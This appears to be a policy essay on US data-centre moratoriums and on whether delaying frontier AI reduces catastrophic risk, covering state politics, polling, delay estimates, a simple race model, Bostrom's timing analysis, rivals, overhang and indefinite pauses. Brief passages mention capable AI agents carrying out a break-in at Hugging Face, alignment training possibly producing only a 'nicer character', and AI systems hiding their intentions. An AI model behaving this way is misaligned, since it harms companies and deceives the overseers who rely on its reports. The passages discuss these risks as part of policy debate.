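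On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person asked what opponents of AI could learn from NIMBYs, residents who say "not in my backyard" to new building. Another called the idea "rather silly", arguing that zoning limits housing by raising its price, which drives out the poor first, whereas AI companies can pay almost any price. The critic added that Google could build somewhere else, since location matters much less for a data centre than for a home. A moratorium avoids the price problem because it blocks rich applicants too, but companies could still build elsewhere unless it covers every place they might go.

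The organisations that want a halt state their aims in more general terms. MIRI writes that survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary". PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general systems. Neither aim requires a ban on building data centres or rules one out.

### Buildings as a stand-in for AI

Purser compares Sanders's bill to a double-bank shot, in which a billiard ball must bounce off two cushions before reaching the pocket. The bill would restrict data-centre construction to limit compute, and limit compute to hold back capabilities, with each step weakening the effect. Governments have limited nuclear weapons fairly well because a weapons programme needs rare materials. A data centre, by contrast, needs land, electricity, cooling, fibre-optic cable and chips, and only the most advanced chips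 are hard to find elsewhere.

Her main example is Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used too much land and energy. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions of dollars to building in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. She also points to the Gulf states, where forecasters expect capacity to grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. She argues that a government that drives construction abroad loses the influence it has over companies on its own soil. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) makes the same objection from a free-market position, arguing that banning one building doesn't reduce the demand for computing.

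Singapore is strong evidence about small places, because it is a city-state with close neighbours eager to take the business. Denver and Seattle are in much the same position, as is New York State, whatever Hochul signs. Singapore is weaker evidence about the whole United States, which by Lacalle's figures has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, compared with about 10 per cent for China. Lacalle opposes moratoriums and gives no source, but if the figures are roughly right, no other country could quickly absorb the computing capacity a national ban displaced. The export controls would also keep American chips out of the countries that tried.

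A reader of Purser's essay made this last point in a reply on Asterisk's site, calling the bill "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". Purser agreed that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass. But she thought America's lead in chips was shrinking, and that the country should not use it to press others to adopt American union rules and environmental standards. She would use export controls separately, as a safety measure. This is a good objection to the bill's conditions, because a country could regulate AI strictly and still lose access to chips because of its labour law.

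Purser's complaint about the definition is also fair. Large cloud and business data centres meet the 20-megawatt test too, and AI made up only about a quarter of all data-centre work in 2025. The bill would delay data centres for online banking and film streaming along with those for frontier AI. That might bother Sanders, who says he wants to protect working people, though not someone who wants to delay AI whatever the side effects.

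She thinks a pause is no substitute for governing AI, so she also asked what legislators planned to do with the time. She would rather protect whistleblowers, expand unemployment insurance and fund an AI safety institute with the power to test frontier models. The legislators' plans are in the bill's conditions, which are a programme for governing AI. But most of that programme has nothing to do with dangerous models, and Congress would have to agree on all of it.

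### Allies who want other things

Jacobin published two opposed essays on the moratoriums. The academic Holly Buck argued against them, describing the campaigns as an attempt to use the familiar tools of NIMBY politics, including red tape, against job losses and carbon emissions. She thought the plan would backfire by concentrating wealth further. The other essay described the suburban homeowners, teenagers and conservative farmers who were blocking data centres as the beginnings of a broad working-class movement.

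Taylor and Levin, both organisers, answered Buck in *The Guardian* in May. They thought she wanted democratic control of AI but hadn't said how to get it when companies such as Meta and xAI could make private deals and reach the president directly. They saw blocking construction as leverage, a view also found in the second Jacobin essay. Data centres are the one part of the AI industry that people can find on a map and protest outside. Buck thought the movement's mixed aims were a weakness, but Taylor and Levin were struck by how much its members agreed on.

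The members do agree on bills, water, noise and corporate power, but extinction ranks far below these. In a survey described by ZNetwork, it came last among the concerns people ranked, and anger was more strongly associated with taking action than fear was. Masley cites a poll in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres, and very few gave reasons related to AI safety.

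People who join the moratorium campaigns because of AI safety therefore have allies who will drop their opposition once the dispute over electricity bills is resolved. That could happen soon. In March Trump invited technology companies to the White House to commit to generating their own power, PBS reported, and SpaceX's Texas project includes 35 gas turbines. A company that builds its own power plant resolves the complaint about the grid, regardless of what AI models it trains. The federal government can also bypass local objections by offering public land, which the Trump administration has begun to promote and congressional Democrats are trying to prevent.

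Allies can also weaken a rule from the inside. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico legislators who first proposed a moratorium, told KRWG she was worried about the new support for it, some of which came from politicians who had backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. She accused them of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Nathan Small, one of the politicians she had in mind, said he had listened to constituents worried about prices and water. The proposals under discussion in New Mexico cover new projects, so they may not affect Project Jupiter, the site that matters most to frontier AI.

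Defenders of the coalition think this drawback is worth accepting. One of Purser's readers compared the coalition with the campaign for more housing, in which developers, libertarians and socialists work together even though some of them detest one another. On this view, the bill introduces people who worry about jobs or rivers to the idea that AI itself could be dangerous.

An ABC News poll found that 66 per cent of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country and 72 per cent opposed building them in their own community. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, found that 49 per cent supported a moratorium and 16 per cent opposed one. Consultancies usually poll for clients, so the November ballot results are better evidence, and they are consistent with the polls.

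It is less clear that the issue belongs to one party, as the critics feared. Voters in both parties dislike data centres. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that 53 per cent of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44 per cent of moderate ones. Abbott, who imposed a pause, is a Republican, and in November the Missouri senator Josh Hawley urged fellow Republicans to back a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But the politicians promising to stop data centres are increasingly Democrats, and the representatives who gathered at the Capitol all were. The CNBC Voter Poll also found that 65 per cent of voters who thought AI and data centres important had voted for a Democrat for Congress.

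### How much delay the fights have bought

The estimated value of projects blocked or delayed by local opposition has risen steeply. One research group counted about $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Taylor and Levin give about $156 billion across 48 projects for the whole of 2025, and Spotlight PA gives roughly $130 billion across at least 75 projects for the first three months of 2026. Lacalle estimates around $198 billion for the first half of 2026, again without a source.

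These totals put a cancelled project in the same category as one that waited three months for a hearing. They also count a project as stopped even if its developer built it in the next county. So they measure how often opponents blocked or delayed a project locally, and are a poor guide to how much computing power was lost.

None of them supports the claim that some given share of the projects planned for 2026 was delayed or cancelled. Lacalle sets his $198 billion beside the $690–725 billion that companies will spend on AI this year. The first figure is over a quarter of the second, but that ratio overstates the share of projects affected, because a project's value covers several years of spending. The yearly figure also includes equipment for sites that nobody opposed. Calculating the share would require a reliable count of planned projects, and there isn't one. In Texas alone, developers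 had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the grid, more than the generating capacity of all but three countries. Most of that will never be built, so dividing by it would make the opposition look trivial.

Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year state ban on data centres would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that none of the blocked centres would be built elsewhere, which Masley thinks is unrealistic.

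A halt in Texas would cause a longer delay than one in an ordinary state. Suppose again that compute doubles each year and algorithms triple its value, and that Texas would have supplied 25 to 30 per cent of the new compute. If Texas added nothing for a year and no project moved to another state, the country would end the year with 1.70 to 1.75 times its original compute instead of twice as much, a delay of about a month. This method probably overstates the delay, because it gives two days for a state with 2 per cent of new capacity, several times Narayanan's figure. Abbott's halt on permits lasted about two months, and an automated system issued permits for half that time.

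The local fights have so far done very little to slow frontier AI. They have been much better at stopping particular data centres, which is what most of the people in them wanted. A ban that could delay AI by months would have to cover the whole country and its chip exports, as the Sanders bill does, and a majority in Congress would have to vote openly for a halt. Slow permitting has not been a substitute for such a ban. When officials wanted data centres, as Abbott's did after the election, the permits came quickly.

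Many people dismissed the movement's demand in October 2025, but a year later it had changed the debate in several elections and the law in hundreds of towns. Hinojosa's moratorium would be the first serious test of whether this political success can slow the industry where it is growing fastest. She has promised to keep the moratorium until the Texas legislature passes protections for residents. The legislature meets in January for a regular session of 140 days, so the pause could be over by summer.

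## When a delay lowers the risk and when it does not

A year without new data centres in Texas would probably set frontier AI back by about a month, and a year-long national freeze by several months. Even if campaigners got enough overlapping rules passed to delay it by four years, the effect on risk would depend on what safety researchers, foreign companies and chip makers did in that time, though people who hold the obstruction position assume that the risk would fall.

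### A small model of the race

Let *T* be the time until somebody builds a dangerous AI system, and *S* the time until researchers can make such a system safe. If *S* is longer than *T*, humanity is on course for disaster. Regulation multiplies *T* by *a* and *S* by *b*, so the safety work finishes in time only if *aT* is greater than *bS*, which is the same as

*a*/*b* > *S*/*T*

A differential slowdown means that the rules slow dangerous work more than safety work, so *a* is larger than *b*. For the delay to lower the risk, the margin must also be large enough to make up for how far behind the safety work is.

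The numbers in this table are invented. Without regulation, a dangerous system would arrive in year 4 and the safety work would finish in year 6, so *a*/*b* has to exceed 1.5 for the safety work to finish first.

| Case | Dangerous system arrives | Safety work finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Year 4 | Year 6 | Too late |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.2 | Year 8 | Year 7.2 | In time |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.8 | Year 8 | Year 10.8 | Too late |
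| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.2, and an unregulated rival | Year 5 | Year 7.2 | Too late |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.8, and an unregulated rival | Year 5 | Year 10.8 | Too late |

A delay is worth something even if it only postpones everyone's death. Grace reports hearing that slowing AI is futile because people would probably just die a few years later. But with *a* = 2, *b* = 1.8 and no rival, everyone lives until year 8 instead of year 4, which most people would gladly accept.

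Nobody knows the real value of *S*/*T*. In the model, regulation changes the outcome only if *S*/*T* lies between 1 and *a*/*b*. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.2, this means that without regulation the safety work would have taken between 1 and 1.67 times as long as the dangerous system. If it would have taken ten times as long, doubling the time available is not enough. If it would have finished first anyway, the rules only postpone AI's benefits, unless they slow the safety work so much that it finishes second.

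Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain because alignment is extremely hard has little to lose from clumsy rules, but should also expect a delay of a few years to do little to reduce the risk.

The model assumes that researchers will one day finish solving alignment and that companies will then use the result. It also assumes that *a*, *b* and the rival's arrival are independent, but most critics of delay argue, in effect, that they are linked.

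### Whether red tape slows safety research as much

A delay can lower the risk even if it slows safety research. In the successful case in the table, the safety work takes a fifth longer than it would have. One reader of Grace's post about the FDA and other slowed technologies was therefore too strict in writing that slowing AI is valuable "if and only if" it can be done without slowing safety research. But the reader also strongly suspected that American red tape might slow safety research disproportionately. If that is right, *b* is larger than *a* and the delay does harm.

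So far the American state laws have probably done little to slow either safety researchers or the companies, which leaves both *a* and *b* close to 1.

During their own pauses in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended some tests of their models along with other work, and meanwhile worked on better safeguards. A halt can therefore speed up one kind of safety work while stopping another, which may include the tests that reveal what a model would do. A slow agency could prolong this problem unless its rules let testing continue.

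### Whether safety work can be done early

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would stall alignment research even without red tape. She noted that before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments, and in her view they achieved very little. She contrasted this with later methods, such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which researchers developed by working with large models. She expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy. In the model, this means that *b* rises whenever *a* does.

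A reader replied that the newer methods may only teach an AI to play a nicer character, without making it care about what its makers want. If so, recent alignment research has made less progress than Belrose claims. The reader also thought it possible that MIRI's theoretical work had failed and that the newer work would fail too.

Nick Bostrom is the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take the danger of AI seriously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he quantified the idea that late safety work is the most productive. He divides the future at the point when AGI becomes possible but nobody has fully deployed it. Before that point, researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will be like, but afterwards they can study it and perhaps use it to help them.

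In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the remaining risk at a rate of 5 per cent a year until AGI is possible. The rate then jumps to 70 per cent a year for about four months, falls to 25 per cent for a year, and later falls to 5 per cent and then 2 per cent. On these figures, a pause of 1.3 years as soon as AGI is possible would remove nearly half of the risk, while the same pause earlier would remove about 6 per cent. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are his assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

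The break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for Belrose and Bostrom's view. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, researchers had sounded optimistic until a few weeks before the incident became public. They learned something from watching capable agents that they had not learned from weaker models, though they still disagree about what it was. One commentator thought the agents' behaviour was weak evidence about their goals, and compared such tests to locking a violent drunk in a liquor store. The incident also shows that working near dangerous capability can cause harm, because researchers learned what they did from an attack on a real company.

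For people who want obstruction, the timing of a delay matters as well as its length. A ban on new data centres delays AI now, when Bostrom thinks safety work is least productive. An agency that reviews finished models acts at a better time, but it delays only their sale. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.

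### Rivals who keep going

Grace sums up the best-known objection to slowing AI as "Do you want to lose an arms race?" People who raise it expect campaigners to slow down mainly the most careful American companies, so that reckless companies build dangerous AI first. A law at least binds all American companies, careful or reckless, but it does not bind Chinese ones. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

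Evidence about how far China is behind has improved. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the best Chinese models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the gap could widen to nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

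Even with a lead of only six months, American companies may be able to slow down without losing much of it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models, copying methods that others have already shown to work, and using American chips. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

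This means a rival's arrival date depends partly on the leader's, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Suppose again that the United States would reach a dangerous system in year 4. A Chinese company that had to find its own way would be 13 or 14 months behind and would get there soon after year 5, about when the hypothetical rival in the table does. By this rough estimate, an American delay without China's cooperation would gain about a year, which is enough only if the safety work is almost finished.

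ChinaTalk also argues that America could limit its companies' computing power without losing its lead over China. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. That may reassure people who fear China, but it also means the limit would slow American companies less than campaigners might hope. Holding models back from release protects the lead even better but delays AI even less, since training continues. So the restrictions that least endanger the lead tend to delay AI the least.

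A treaty could slow both countries. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, predicts that someone would break any such agreement within three or four years. Antra argues that a secret AI would make its owner richer and more powerful from the start, whereas weapons of mass destruction are useful mainly when other countries know about them. Antra also argues that improving AI takes less computing power than people suppose. Researchers seldom try on a small scale now because they expect the leading companies to get there first, and a ban on those companies would remove that reason. This is one person's forecast, and antra gives no evidence for the three or four years. But the point about incentives is sound, and it suggests that the rival in the model need not be China.

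### What builds up during a pause

A pause can also leave an overhang, meaning unused potential, such as chips or known methods, that causes a jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Suppose Congress bans the largest training runs from year 2 to year 5, and companies would otherwise have built a dangerous system in year 4. If chips and methods also stood still during the ban, the system would arrive in year 7. If both kept improving at their usual pace, companies could build it almost as soon as the ban ended, so the ban would have delayed it by about one year instead of three. Safety researchers would also have missed the intermediate models they expected to learn from, which is why Belrose thought a temporary pause would make a sudden leap in AI more likely.

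A critic answered that nobody was proposing to stop everything and then remove every limit at once. That is true of most serious proposals, which would replace a pause with lasting regulation. But few politicians plan how a pause will end, and Governor Abbott simply dropped his pause in Texas after the election.

The size of the overhang depends on what a rule restricts. A cap on training runs leaves companies free to buy chips, so both chips and methods accumulate. A ban on new data centres limits the number of chips in use, but methods keep improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, each chip would accomplish 27 times as much after three years. Scarcity may even encourage better methods. 80,000 Hours credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with getting much more out of fewer chips.

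A slow permit office has an advantage over a pause. It doesn't stop companies altogether or set a date on which everything resumes, so they keep using their chips and methods. AI capabilities would jump only if Congress suddenly abolished the office. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show how large an overhang of unused chips and methods can grow, so the evidence on overhangs has changed less than the evidence on China.

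### How much the starting odds matter

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about delay because they start from different estimates of the danger. Bostrom's paper shows how much this matters. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, if all they care about is how long they can expect to live. His simplest model assumes that:

- people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence;
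- a successful launch would cure ageing, after which they could expect to live 1,400 years;
- a failed launch would kill everyone at once;
- safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year.

If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would give people longer lives on average whenever the risk was below about 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than 40. Bostrom says he does not mean that a risk that high is acceptable. The table gives his answers to the more useful question of how long to wait.

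| Fall in the remaining risk each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

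Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, that threshold is 18.6 per cent, whatever the starting risk. At that level, another year of waiting would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die of other causes before the launch.

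Someone who starts at 80 per cent should therefore want more than a decade of delay, while someone who starts at 5 per cent should want none. The first person might accept a clumsy rule if it provided that delay. Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, is close to the dividing line and should want about eight months if he accepted the other assumptions. He has said that short, carefully tailored pauses could help a lot.

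The results depend heavily on the assumption that a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life. Bostrom also considers a milder benefit, in which it gives them 60 years of remaining life instead of 40. Under the formula, with the same 10 per cent yearly progress, people should then wait until the risk falls to 6.4 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, that takes almost 11 years, compared with a wait of eight months under the original assumption. Bostrom's refinements change the answer by less. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives. It is shorter if life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, or if society gives priority to old, sick and poor people, whom waiting harms more.

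Most people who support obstruction would reject the more basic assumption that only people now alive count. In 2003, Bostrom himself counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes a middle position, suggesting that launching AGI at a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity because other dangers threaten people while they wait.

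Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected that living people care about their children and humanity's survival, so a calculation that leaves this out fails even the living. One wrote that the paper's moral assumption settles the answer in advance and that "the rest is just fancy dress-up work". Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the assumption all things considered, but that it could be one part of a sensible view, and that governments in practice care little about people not yet conceived. Another reader pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people, for example by helping a few powerful people enslave the rest. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treated Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent".

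The criticism of the moral assumption is right, and Bostrom largely concedes it. But the paper is still a useful test for anyone who supports delay for the sake of people now alive, as most politicians would have to. It also shows a weakness in Lowenstein's reasoning. In Bostrom's results, waiting achieves nothing if safety research makes no progress, even at a starting risk of 80 or 95 per cent. So someone who supports delay and thinks researchers have no promising ideas has to believe that waiting will produce some.

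The initial estimate of AI risk matters even more when the rules themselves might do damage. Belrose put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe at 1 to 2 per cent, and the chance that a successful worldwide pause would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. On those estimates, even a pause that removed all AI risk would be nowhere near worth the risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is 90 per cent likely might accept that risk.

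In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra describes regulation passed after an accident as a bet, with even odds of producing good rules or permanently damaging alignment research. In this example, good rules would raise the chance of a good future to 80 per cent, and bad ones would reduce it to zero. The average is 40 per cent, so only people who put the chance below 40 per cent without regulation should take the bet. The post's writer favoured a pause at the start of the conversation and was more wary by the end. Part of the disagreement was about values, since antra would accept some futures in which people no longer hold power, and many people who fear AI would not.

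### Delays that never end

In the model, the safety work always finishes before the dangerous system arrives if the delay is long enough. If *a* were 4 instead of 2, the dangerous system would arrive in year 16, and with *b* = 1.2 the safety work would still finish in year 7.2. People would wait almost nine years for a technology that researchers already knew how to make safe. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could save even a small fraction of them, the extra wait would lead to millions of avoidable deaths.

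People who want sclerosis have to take this seriously, because the ratchet that makes rules accumulate also makes them hard to remove. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance at between 10 and 50 per cent that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He described three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning.
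- They could extend a temporary pause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all of them.
- They could make the rules so strict that nobody can comply. It remained legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has been almost flat since 1990.

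The obstruction position is a plan for the last of these. Barnett thought any pause would tend to continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its intentions, and a demand for proof might go unmet for decades. Overhang makes this worse, because the longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump people would fear when it ended. Other groups, such as workers who want to protect their jobs, could also take over the pause.

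Bostrom gives another reason, that delay can become a habit. He compares it to someone who means to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer. If they are usually neither very old nor very sick, each new group will have the same reason to postpone.

Barnett thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, and better methods cut the amount of computing needed even faster, so one day almost anybody could afford to train a dangerous system. He noted that governments have failed even to get rid of tax havens, and that the rewards for breaking an AI ban would be far greater. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thought the evidence fell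 well short of that.

The objection that rivals would keep going and the objection that a delay could become permanent weaken each other. Bostrom observes that when a leading company pauses by itself, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban has no such limit, since AI development could not continue anywhere. Slow and clumsy regulation in the United States alone would probably not stop AI for good, because companies abroad would continue developing it. Belrose avoided this conflict by arguing separately that a worldwide pause would probably fail and that it would be dangerous if it succeeded.

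A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum answered Barnett with the history of nuclear power. American regulators tightened the rules until building new stations was no longer worth the money, while other industries kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would finish no newly started nuclear power station before 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, economic collapse or an Orwellian police state. American restrictions also seem to have slowed nuclear research around the world, and countries that still build reactors mostly use pre-1970 designs. The writer expected investors and researchers to move to other fields during a long AI pause, so methods would improve much more slowly than Barnett supposed.

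This is a good answer to the claim that long restraint requires tyranny. It is weaker evidence that restraint does little harm, because power stations burned coal and gas instead and the pollution killed people. AI may also be harder to contain than nuclear power, since Barnett expects that someone could eventually train a dangerous AI on cheap hardware. The writer admits that the examples cover about 50 years and provide little evidence about restraint lasting a thousand.

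Even 50 years is a long time for people who hope that AI will cure them. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, 71 per cent of people now alive would die during a delay of that length. Lowenstein would think this a small sacrifice, but someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent would be giving up a four-in-five chance of a cure.
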